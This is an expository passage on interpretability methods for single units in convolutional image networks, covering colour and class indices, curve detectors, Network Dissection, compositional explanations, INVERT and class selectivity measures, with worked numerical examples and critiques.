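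Many of the resulting pictures clearly show oriented edges in the first layer, blobs, bars and textures in the second, and dog faces, cars and flowers further up. Others are blurred because the crops differ a lot. Rafegas and colleagues speculate that units with a clear neuron feature are closer to a localist code and blurred ones closer to a distributed code. The phase-invariant units in VGG-19 are a reason to doubt this. If a unit responds to fine stripes in any position, some of its crops have light stripes where others have dark ones, and the average is plain grey. Its neuron feature would be blurred even though it responds to one simple pattern.

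### An index for colour

The colour index measures how far the colours in the neuron feature vary along a direction other than light to dark. Rafegas and colleagues place every pixel of the neuron feature in an opponent colour space, which has one axis for intensity and two for colour, roughly red against green and blue against yellow. They then use principal component analysis to find the direction v in which the pixels vary most. With b as the intensity axis, the index is

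α = (1/90°) · arccos( b · v / (‖b‖ ‖v‖) )

The index is the angle between the direction v in which a neuron feature varies and the intensity axis, as a fraction of a right angle. In coordinates of intensity, red–green and blue–yellow, a grey neuron feature has v = (1, 0, 0), an angle of 0 degrees and an index of 0. One that varies equally in intensity and from red to green has v = (1, 1, 0), an angle of 45 degrees and an index of 0.5. If only the colour varies, the index is 1. Pixels at which the crops agree count for more, so a small red spot that all the crops share can still raise the index.

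By this measure, 40% of the units in the first layer of VGG-M are colour-selective, 30% in the second and about 20% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers still contain more colour-selective units than the first because they are bigger. A layer of 512 units has about 102 (20%), while the first layer, with 96 units, has about 38 (40%).

Rafegas and colleagues take this as evidence against a common belief that colour is dispensable for recognising objects. They also tested the whole network on the same photographs with and without colour. Removing the colour raised the top-1 error, the share of photographs for which the network's first guess is wrong, from 27.5% to 51.1%. The top-5 error, the share for which the right class is not among the first five guesses, rose from 10.1% to 26.4%. This is good evidence that VGG-M relies on colour, but weaker evidence that recognition requires it, because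 the network was trained on colour photographs and might have done much better if trained on grey ones. The test also does not isolate the effect of the colour-selective units, since removing colour changes the input to every unit.

The index can also miss units that are sensitive to colour. Rafegas and colleagues designed it to give a low value when the crops have many different colours, as these average to grey. A unit that responds to any vivid colour but not to grey pictures would therefore get a low index. So would a unit that responds only when colour is absent. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, which sorts the early units of another network into groups, includes a group of detectors for black-and-white versus colour. If such a detector responds to the black-and-white side, its preferred crops are grey and its colour index is close to 0, even though its response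 depends heavily on colour.

### An index for class

The second index uses the labels of the preferred images instead of their pixels. Each class gets a share of the unit's activation, equal to the summed weights w(j) of its crops divided by the summed weights of all N crops. M is the smallest number of classes whose shares add up to a chosen threshold. The class index is then

γ = (N − M) / (N − 1)

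If all 100 crops belong to one class, the index is 99/99 = 1. If they come from 20 classes and the threshold is 100%, it is 80/99, or 0.81. If every crop is from a different class, it is 0. For comparison, 100 pictures drawn at random from 1,000 equally large classes would come from about 95 of them, for an index of 0.05. (The better-known class selectivity index is a different measure, which compares average responses to whole classes.)

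Rafegas and colleagues found that class-selective units become more common with depth, the reverse of the trend for colour. They report no class selectivity in the shallow layers, although they also mention a unit for digital clocks in the second layer. About 5% of units in the third layer are quite selective. In the fifth layer, more than half of the units have an index above 0.6, meaning their preferred crops come from at most 40 classes, and 20% of the units have crops from fewer than 20 classes. One unit in that layer is selective for ladybugs. The two trends fit the common view that early layers compute simple features shared by most classes and later layers compute more specialised ones.

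These figures all use a threshold of 100%, which makes the index sensitive to stray crops. If 81 of a unit's crops show pugs and the other 19 come from 19 different classes, M is 20 and the index is 0.81, the same as for a unit with five crops from each of 20 classes. With a threshold of 80% and equal weights, the pug unit would score 1 and the other unit would score 0.85. The weights make no difference at a threshold of 100%, because every class has to be included however small its share.

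### What the strongest responses leave out

Both indices depend on at most 100 crops out of 1.2 million photographs. Two units whose 100 preferred crops all show ladybugs would both get a class index of 1, even if one is inactive for everything else and the other responds 60% as strongly to strawberries, tomatoes and red cars. Their colour indices may also be identical, because the 70% cutoff excludes these weaker responses from the calculation. The indices also don't show whether either unit responds to the roughly a thousand other ladybug photographs in the training set.

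Rafegas and colleagues plotted the ranked responses for a sample of units and found that they differ greatly. Some units stay active for almost every image in the ranking, while the responses of others drop steeply after the first few. A high index is therefore evidence of what a unit prefers, but it does not show how narrowly the unit is tuned.

### Tuning curves from artificial pictures

To measure tuning, one needs pictures that differ in one property and in nothing else. Photographs rarely do, so researchers draw the pictures. The standard pattern is the one that neuroscientists have long shown to animals, a grating of light and dark stripes. *IRIS* (2026), which tests vision transformers for orientation tuning, uses gratings that fade out towards the edges:

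G(x, y) = cos(2πf · u + φ) · exp(−(u² + v²) / (2σ²))

Here x and y are measured from the centre of the pattern, u = x cos θ + y sin θ is the distance across the stripes, and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ the distance along them. The angle θ sets the orientation of the stripes, f how closely they are spaced, φ their phase, and σ the size of the patch. Changing only θ rotates the stripes and leaves the other properties the same.

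A unit's response to a striped pattern depends on the pattern's orientation, stripe width, phase and contrast together, so measuring a tuning curve for orientation requires a decision about the other three. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), a study of networks that predict the activity of neurons in the mouse visual cortex, first averages the response at each orientation over all phases and stripe widths, and takes the orientation with the highest average as the preferred one. At that orientation, it averages over phase to find the preferred stripe width. It then keeps the preferred orientation and stripe width fixed while it varies phase and contrast separately.

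Averaging over phase can change which orientation a unit is found to prefer, much as pooling does. Suppose a unit's response to vertical stripes is 8 in one phase and 0 in the opposite phase, while its response to horizontal stripes is 5 in both. The averages are 4 for vertical and 5 for horizontal, so the unit prefers horizontal stripes. With the maximum over phase instead, the values are 8 and 5, and it prefers vertical stripes.

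*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018) tested AlexNet's units with 362 simple shapes that physiologists had designed for V4, an area of the monkey visual cortex that responds to parts of outlines. Some units had shape tuning like that of V4 neurons. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) determined which hues most excite and most inhibit each unit. Trained networks favoured green and magenta, and deeper networks had more units excited by blue and inhibited by yellow, red or green. The colour index cannot detect that inhibition, because the inhibiting colours never appear among the preferred crops.

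Researchers also have to think of the right property to vary. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) lists several that earlier researchers found by hand in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Some of these, such as the number of fruits in a picture, the number of people and the blur of foliage, would not be found by testing with gratings. The list also includes the orientation of curves, the subject of the most detailed study of single units in an image network.

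### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined ten units in 3b, a middle layer of InceptionV1. They argue that each unit detects curves at one orientation, whatever the curve's colour, brightness or texture. They chose curves because researchers disagreed about whether units in general correspond to meaningful features. Most researchers accepted that first-layer units detect edges, and curves are only a modest step beyond edges and easy to draw. Much of the work concerns unit 379.

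Cammarata and colleagues consider the simplest claim, that a strong response reliably indicates a curve, easy to show. But it would be true even if the unit responded to something that merely accompanies curves, or had a second function at lower levels of activity, so they tried to exclude such alternatives with several kinds of evidence.

Many of the pictures that excite unit 379 most show clocks, so a ranking alone would suggest that it detects clocks. To find out which part of the picture mattered, Cammarata and colleagues looked one layer back. The unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the activations in that layer, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives its exact contribution. They then used activation maximisation to draw the features that contributed most, and the drawings showed the curve of the clock's rim. This avoids most of the problems with attribution maps,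 because different methods should give similar results for a single weighted sum. However, somebody still has to interpret the drawings of the earlier layer's units.

Another possibility is that the unit responds to two unrelated things. Activation maximisation produced curves every time, even with an added term that rewarded differences between the pictures, so it is unlikely that the unit responds about equally to curves and, say, car fronts. The method could still miss a weaker second response, because the search always moves towards the strongest one.

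For weaker responses, Cammarata and colleagues sampled ImageNet pictures from the whole range of activation. The average pre-activation is about −200, and the unit is active in only 11% of cases. The pictures change gradually along the range:

- The strongest responses are to clear curves at the preferred orientation.
- Weak responses are to flawed curves, which are too flat, say, or slightly off the angle.
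- Pre-activations near zero come mostly from straight lines and pictures without arcs.
- The most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing the unit's responses. He drew a fixed number from each range of activation and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated pictures and opposing curves. The labels matched the activations well. This makes it unlikely that the unit has a common second function, though a sample of that size could miss a rare one.

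One person labelled all the pictures, and some that he had marked as unrelated to curves activated the unit. When Cammarata and colleagues drew the contributing features for these pictures, they saw faint curves that he had missed, and they suggest that the unit may be better than a person at finding curves. That is possible but generous, because if the contributing features are mostly pieces of curves, a drawing of them will look curved even if the picture contains no real curve. The labeller also reports that after hundreds of curves he began to see afterimages and could no longer be sure of the subtle ones.

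The sampling also hides how rare strong responses are. Across the whole dataset, the frequency of a response falls exponentially with its size, and most pictures labelled "curve" appear to activate the unit weakly or not at all. Its purity is high at strong activations, but its coverage seems low. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors, which matter a great deal when clear curves are so rare, so they give no figure for coverage.

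Cammarata and colleagues prefer to weight each level of response by its size as well as its frequency. If, out of 1,000 pictures, 100 produce a response of 10 and 5 produce a response of 300, the strong responses are under 5% of the active cases but 60% of the total activity (1,500 out of 2,500). With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's activity. They call the measure conservative and consider the result consistent with a curve detector. But the remaining 45% is a lot to attribute to labelling errors and noisy pictures, and a sceptic could reasonably want it explained.

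Drawn curves allow more controlled tests than photographs, because the experimenter knows the exact orientation and radius of each curve. Simple line drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. The drawings contained no clock, wheel or other object, so the unit doesn't need one to respond. Changing the curve's colour or filling in the shape made little difference, which rules out a preference for a particular colour or material. The unit also responded to curves with a wide range of radii.

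This tolerance might extend to any shape that points the right way. A straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, and the unit does respond partially to edges within a narrow band of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues tested this possibility with drawn angles, made of two straight lines that meet at a corner. The unit responded somewhat when either line matched part of the preferred curve, and most when the whole angle came closest to it. As they gradually rounded the corner into an arc, the peak response rose at every step. This is good evidence that curvature itself matters, although angles are only one of many possible test shapes.

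The evidence for the ten units as a group is a joint tuning curve, in which each unit's response forms a bell shape around its preferred orientation and one unit's response begins where another's fades. This rules out the possibility that the ten units just happen to respond to ten different curved objects. Units that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill the gaps in coverage.

All this evidence comes from showing the network pictures, so a unit could still respond unexpectedly to an untested one. The weights determine the response to every picture, so examining them provides a different kind of check. *Curve Circuits* (2021) works out from the weights how the network computes the curve units, then uses the main ideas to build artificial curve units by hand. These respond approximately as the natural ones do over a range of radii and orientations. This agreement would be unlikely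 if the natural units worked on an unrelated principle. However, the comparison uses drawn curves, so it provides less evidence about responses to photographs that contain no curve.

The units don't behave exactly like simple curve detectors. Tiny changes in the orientation or radius of a drawn curve can shift the response by several standard deviations, so the smooth, bump-shaped tuning curve is only an approximation. The units also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues suggest several explanations, including wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, but don't favour any of them.

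Units in the layers next to 3b show why several kinds of evidence are useful. Curve units in the layer before 3b also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which is visible in a tuning curve but not in a preferred image. In tests with drawn curves, unit 406 in the layer after 3b looks like a detector for upward curves, but it has puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Its preferred photographs show the rims of cups and pans from an angle, and Cammarata and colleagues conclude that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

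The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve units but spent months. In their experience, a quick look at an optimised picture and a few dataset examples is usually enough to identify the main function of a group of units. Unit 406 shows that a quick look can mislead, but a network has thousands of units, too many to spend months on every ten.

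## Overlap with labelled concepts: Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced *Network Dissection*, a method that automatically labels every unit of a convolutional network. It compares the places where a unit is strongly active with the outlines of labelled things in tens of thousands of images, and names the unit after the thing whose outlines match best. By this measure, a unit is selective for lamps if its strong activations cover lamps and little else.

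### From activation maps to a label

Bau and colleagues built their probing dataset, Broden, by merging five existing collections. It has about 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, which include objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. Software assigned each pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black" for a black pixel on a cat's leg. Some concepts have far more examples than others, with an average of 38 images for each scene label and 854 for each part label.

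The method then treats each unit as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and store the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image, blending neighbouring cells to fill in the new pixels, and mark every pixel that reaches T. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the mask and the concept's outline, and divide by the number that lie in either.
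5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest ratio, and call the unit a detector if that ratio exceeds 0.04.

The ratio is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|

Here M(k, x) is the mask of unit k on image x, and L(c, x) is the outline of concept c in that image. The sums run only over images that have at least one label of the same kind as c, because some source collections lack labels for some kinds of concept.

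Suppose the dataset has three small images, and we want to score a unit for "lamp":

| Image | Pixels in the mask | Pixels labelled "lamp" | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp, switched on | 6 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Bedroom lamp, switched off | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Full moon over a street | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 18 | 5 | 23 |

The IoU is 5/23, or 0.22. Counted in pixels, the unit's purity is 5/10 and its coverage is 5/18, and lowering either one lowers the score. Because the method adds up the pixels before dividing, a large lamp affects the score more than a small one.

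Each mask is a heatmap of one image, used here only as raw data for the score. If a unit responds to fur, its masks on rabbits enlarge the union for "dog" and lower the unit's score for that concept. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each unit produces nearly 12 million activations over 60,000 images. The top 0.5% is about 59,000 activations, or an average of about one cell per image.

### Results by layer and training task

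*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, compares the labels with people's descriptions of units in an AlexNet that classifies scenes. People had written short phrases for each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and other people had confirmed or rejected the phrases. For each unit with a confirmed phrase, raters then saw fifteen images with the active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase fitted most of the patches, without knowing whether it came from a person or Network Dissection.

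| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a confirmed phrase | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – for a colour or texture | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| – for an object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Human phrases that fitted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels that fitted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

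Colours and textures dominate the early layers, and objects dominate the last one. The automatic labels are also best in the last layer, though there they do well for scenes (86%) and badly for textures (39%). This check is easier to pass than it may seem, because it leaves out the 62 units in layer 5 for which people had found no valid phrase, and because the fifteen images come from the top of the unit's range, as do the labels.

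In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a similar trend in a VGG-16 that classifies scenes. They replaced the hand-drawn outlines with ones that a segmentation network predicted for 1,825 concepts, and set the threshold at 1%. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar".

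The detectors a network develops also depend on its training task. Bau, Zhou and colleagues found more distinct detectors in networks trained on scenes than in networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising the objects in it. Networks trained without human labels, such as by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One network that learned to colour grey photographs, and so never received colour as input, had almost no colour detectors. Its best match was the texture "dotted", with an IoU of 0.14.

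Zhou and colleagues also retrained an ImageNet network on scenes and found that 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their label. The other 117 changed, including one that switched from white dogs to waterfalls. Of these, 96 switched to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour. This suggests that a label such as "dog" often leaves out simpler features that the unit also depends on.

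Comparisons between architectures are less reliable. ResNet-152 has the most distinct detectors and AlexNet the fewest, but ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer and AlexNet has 256. VGG-16 has the most distinct detectors relative to the number of units in the layer.

### Single units against random directions

A layer's output at one position is a list of numbers, one per unit, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Any other direction in that space is a weighted sum of units, and one can dissect it in the same way. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random directions are as interpretable as single units. If so, it would make little sense to ask what a particular unit detects.

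Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They replaced the layer's output f(x) with Qf(x), where Q is a random rotation, so that each new unit is a mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and leave every classification unchanged. But when they dissected the rotated layer, they found 80% fewer distinct detectors. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

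Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene network and an ImageNet network, and interpretability fell in both. When they retrained the scene network's upper layers on the rotated output, accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network's single units match concepts.

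This is good evidence that single units are special compared with random directions. It doesn't show that they are the best directions, since a mixture of 256 units is a weak rival. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used a stronger one, a combination of units chosen for each concept. They predict the concept's outline as

M(x) = σ( Σ w(k) · [A(k, x) > T(k)] )

where the bracket is 1 wherever unit k exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, w(k) is a weight learned for that concept, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Pixels above 0.5 belong to the predicted outline. Network Dissection corresponds to giving all the weight to one unit.

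On images not used to learn the weights, the combination matched or beat the best single unit for 92% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 76% in its fifth. In the fifth layer, performance peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The best single unit missed many dogs and trains altogether because none of its activations there passed the threshold.

Fong and Vedaldi calculate IoU only over images that contain the concept, so a "dog" combination's score would not fall if it also responded to horses in pictures without dogs. Their second test would penalize this, because it measures how well a combination detects whether an image contains the concept at all. On that test, combinations in the fifth layer did at least as well as the best single unit for 88% of concepts. Most of the exceptions were concepts with very few training examples.

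These results are consistent with the rotation experiment, because a dog unit can detect dogs much better than a random mixture does and still do worse than the same unit with a few others added. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) goes further and learns directions for a whole layer. In ResNet-18, 407 of its directions passed the 0.04 cut-off, together covering 269 concepts.

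### The threshold and the cut-off

The threshold gives every unit a mask of about the same total size, 0.5% of the dataset, however strong or weak its responses are. This limits the score for large concepts. If a concept covers a share q of all pixels and the mask lies entirely inside it, the IoU is 0.005/q. For a concept that covers 20% of the pixels this is 0.025, so the unit would fail the cut-off even if it were never strongly active anywhere else. (Leaving out images without labels of the right kind changes these figures somewhat.)

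A looser threshold raises the limit and changes the labels. Zhou and colleagues tried values from 0.25% to 4% and found that looser thresholds gave more units broad labels, such as colours. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but both were labelled "brown" at looser settings. Zhou and colleagues prefer the tight threshold because it shows what is distinctive about each unit. That is reasonable, but "horse" then describes the unit's strongest responses, and the weaker ones might depend mostly on colour.

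The cut-off of 0.04 is well above chance. A mask scattered at random over 0.5% of the pixels has an expected IoU of at most about 0.005 with any concept, so a detector scores at least eight times that. But 0.04 is low in absolute terms. If the mask and the concept have the same area, just under 8% of the mask has to fall on the concept. Bau, Zhou and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The rankings are therefore better supported than the claim that any one unit is a detector, which Gale and colleagues have disputed for units labelled as bus detectors.

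Some of the mismatch comes from coarse activation maps, which cannot trace an outline exactly. The airplane unit found by Bau, Zhu and colleagues has an IoU of only 0.09, but its peak activation detects whether an ImageNet photograph contains an airplane with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (the average of its accuracy on photographs with and without airplanes). That is impressive for a unit trained without airplane labels, but airplanes make up only two of the 1,000 classes. If the unit is equally accurate on both groups, it wrongly flags about 14% of the photographs in the other 998 classes, and only about one in 85 of the photographs it flags shows an airplane.

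In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) replace the single threshold with several ranges. They sort a unit's non-zero activations into five clusters. For each cluster, they mask the pixels whose activation lies between its lowest and highest values and calculate a separate IoU. In ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.27 for the weakest cluster and 0.09 for the strongest.

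IoU values from masks of different sizes are not comparable, because a large mask overlaps well with common colours. They therefore do not show that weak activations are easier to interpret. Most labels for weak activations were combinations such as "black or blue or grey", and La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of label from untrained networks. They classed 93% of the weakest clusters as unspecialised, compared with none of the strongest.

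The middle ranges are more informative. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, though they call this judgement subjective.

### From one label to a formula

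Step 5 keeps one label even when a unit responds to several things. One GoogLeNet unit, among the network's best dog detectors, also responds to horses. Another, labelled "airplane" with an IoU of 0.144, responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, keep the mask and the IoU but let the label be a logical formula that combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose the moon in the three small images has its own label, which covers 5 pixels, including the 4 in the unit's mask. For "lamp OR moon", the intersection is 5 + 4 = 9 and the union is 11 + 8 + 5 = 24, so the IoU rises from 0.22 to 0.38.

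For the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Part of this increase is automatic, because the candidates always include the best single label, so allowing longer formulas can never lower the best score. But some formulas correct a misleading label. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula includes pitches, baseball fields, and tennis and volleyball courts, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17.

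A formula with OR can fit a unit that responds to one thing or a unit that responds to several. "Lamp OR moon", for example, fits both a unit for glowing round shapes and a unit with two unrelated functions. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by eye and judged that 69% had a coherent meaning, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. In 28 of the 88 coherent cases, the words in the formula had no obvious connection but the images did. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit for vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

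There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends only those. This can miss the best formula if its first part scores poorly. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found a way to rule out this error. They rewrite IoU as

IoU = (I₁ + I₂) / (N + E₁ + E₂)

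where N is the size of the mask, I counts the concept's pixels inside the mask and E those outside it. The subscript 1 stands for pixels with exactly one label and 2 for pixels with several. For "lamp" in the example, this is 5/(10 + 13), the same 5/23 as before.

The split helps because the effect of AND, OR or AND NOT on pixels with one label can be calculated exactly from stored counts. For the other pixels, the counts give upper and lower limits. Suppose the best formula so far scores 0.38, the mask has 10 pixels, and another formula has 20 pixels outside the mask. Adding concepts with OR cannot reduce those 20, and the overlap cannot exceed 10, so no such extension can score more than 10/30, or 0.33. The algorithm can therefore discard all these extensions without checking them.

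For formulas of up to three concepts on Broden, the search took about 96 minutes per unit, compared with 99 minutes for ordinary beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that checking every formula would take about 400 million hours. Beam search returned a non-optimal formula for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161.

Beam search's formulas scored only slightly below the best ones. Among the units where the two differed, using the best formula raised the average IoU from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet, and by even less in the other two. The meaning can change more than the score, however. For one unit, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", which does not require the sink to be white. A formula is best only for a given threshold, vocabulary and maximum length, and changing the threshold can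 alter a label far more than replacing beam search's formula with the best one.

### Missing concepts and AUC

A unit that responds to something Broden has no label for, such as the corner of a room, scores low and looks uninterpretable, or it may get the nearest available label. For example, Network Dissection chose "crosswalk" for a unit that people had described as "horizontal lines". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets researchers name any concepts instead of relying on a fixed list, and uses a segmentation model to outline them. The scores then depend on how well that model segments.

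Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, do without outlines. Their method, INVERT, pools each activation map into one number per image and replaces IoU with AUC, the probability that the unit responds more to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it:

AUC = (pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher response) / (all pairs)

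If two images with lamps produce responses of 9 and 4, and three without lamps produce 5, 2 and 1, the lamp image has the higher response in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Chance level is 0.5. The method needs only image labels, so it also works for units that have no activation map, and it can be used to search for formulas as Mu and Andreas do. But it ignores location. If lamps always stand on tables, AUC cannot distinguish a lamp unit from a table unit, whereas IoU can.

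Adding new concepts is easy and can change a unit's label. With ImageNet's labels, INVERT named a ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 100 images with watermarks, half in Chinese characters and half in Latin ones, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

They also tested both methods on output units, where the correct label for each unit is the class it was trained to predict. For three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of units and Network Dissection for 19% to 20%. That comparison favours INVERT, because these units produce a single number per image and Network Dissection needs a map. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs are maps, both methods scored 95% on one, while INVERT scored 99% and Network Dissection 95% on the other.

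Bykov and colleagues worry that a small IoU could be due to chance, and AUC comes with a standard significance test. But searching many labels for the best match weakens that test. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories as candidates, a unit that responded at random would pass the test at the usual 5% level for about 74 of them, so the result for the winning label must be corrected for the number of candidates.

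AUC also tends to favour narrow concepts. The best formula for one unit, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", has an AUC of 0.96 and covers 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required a formula to cover at least 1%, the best AUC fell to 0.82. For a rare concept, the AUC can be very high even if the unit's preferred images show something else. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 images contain a lamp, and that 500 images without one excite the unit more than any lamp image does. If the lamp images outrank all the rest, the AUC is 0.99, but none of the unit's 500 preferred images contains a lamp.

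## Selectivity for an object class and the dispute over object detectors

Researchers described units as detectors before Network Dissection. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported that a network trained only to name scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, had developed units that detect beds, lamps and people. Six years later, Gale and colleagues measured thousands of units and concluded that networks of this kind have no object detectors in their hidden layers, the layers between input and output.

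Much of the disagreement is about what a detector has to do. A good smoke detector sounds at nearly every fire (high coverage) and rarely at anything else (high purity). Zhou and colleagues' criterion measures only the purity of a unit's strongest responses.

### The original claim

Zhou and colleagues studied a network with AlexNet's design trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they took the 60 pictures that activated it most and cropped them to the region that drove the response. To find the size of this region, they covered a small square of the picture at each of about 5,000 positions and recorded how the response changed. In the last convolutional layer, the region was about 72 pixels wide on average, although a unit there can in principle respond to an area 195 pixels wide.

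Online workers then described in their own words what the 60 cut-outs had in common and marked the ones that didn't fit. A unit's purity is the share of its cut-outs that fitted. Zhou and colleagues set a purity threshold of 75%, which about 60% of the units in each layer met. Among the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, they found that 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, each a different type. Another 115 units did not detect objects.

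They also found that the number of units devoted to an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scenes, but at 0.84 with how often it is the most useful object for recognising a kind of scene. This makes it plausible that the network learns objects because they help with its task. They then used the units' activation maps to outline objects in a separate set of fully labelled pictures, and many units did this well. This is better evidence than the purity scores because it tests the units on pictures other than the 60 that activated them most.

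### Scoring a unit against a class

Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's class labels instead of free descriptions. Martin (2021), one of Gale's co-authors, explains in the thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks* that this lets a researcher test a unit against a complete list of classes, because every picture has exactly one class label. Nobody can write a complete list of features such as "collar" or "outdoors".

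The candidate measures are easiest to compare on a small example. Suppose a unit responds to four pictures of Monarch butterflies with values of 10, 9, 5 and 0, and to ten other pictures with 7, 2, 1 and seven zeros.

| Measure | Definition | Score for "Monarch" |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Every picture in the class gets a higher response than every picture outside it | No, since 0 is below 7 |
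| Purity of the top pictures | Share of the highest-ranked pictures that belong to the class | 2/2 for the top two, 2/3 for the top three |
| Coverage at perfect purity | Share of the class that ranks above every other picture | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Class selectivity index | Mean response to the class minus mean response to the rest, divided by their sum | (6 − 1)/(6 + 1) = 0.71 |
| Maximum informedness | Coverage + specificity − 1, at the threshold where this is highest | 0.75 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.65 |

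Specificity is the share of pictures outside the class that stay below the threshold. Here the best threshold lies between 2 and 5, where three of the four Monarchs pass and nine of the ten other pictures don't. Informedness is 0 if the same share of both groups passes, and 1 if the threshold separates them completely. Gale and colleagues call coverage "recall" or "hit rate", and purity "precision". With real data, one calculates each measure for every class and reports the class with the highest score.

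Localist selectivity is by far the strictest of the five. It comes from the work of Jeffrey Bowers, who also co-wrote the Gale study. He and his colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to recall lists of words, and found units that met this standard. One such unit was more active for every word containing the letter "j" than for any word without it.

### What the class selectivity index measures

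The index is the most widely used of these measures and the easiest to misread. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

index = (μ(max) − μ(rest)) / (μ(max) + μ(rest))

where μ(max) is the unit's mean response to its favoured class and μ(rest) its mean response to all other classes. For a channel, they first averaged the activation map. If responses are never negative, the index runs from 0, when all classes get the same mean response, to 1, when only one class gets any response at all.

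The index depends only on the ratio of the two means, which is (1 + s)/(1 − s) for an index of s. An index of 0.5 means that the favoured class gets three times the mean response of the rest, and 0.9 means 19 times. A unit with a high index can still get most of its activation from outside the favoured class, because the other classes together contain many more pictures. If a unit's mean response is 10 to its favoured class and 0.5 to everything else, its index is 9.5/10.5, or 0.90. With 1,000 equally common classes, the other 999 contribute 999 × 0.5 = 499.5 to the total activation for every 10 from the favoured class, so 98% of the total comes from pictures outside that class.

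A few pictures can also determine the index. Gale and colleagues constructed a unit that responds to a single picture and to no others. Its index is 1, the same as for a unit that responds strongly to every picture in the class and to none outside it. Conversely, the index can be low for a unit that separates a class perfectly. A unit that responds at 0.9 to every picture in one class and at 0.8 to every other picture has an index of only 0.06.

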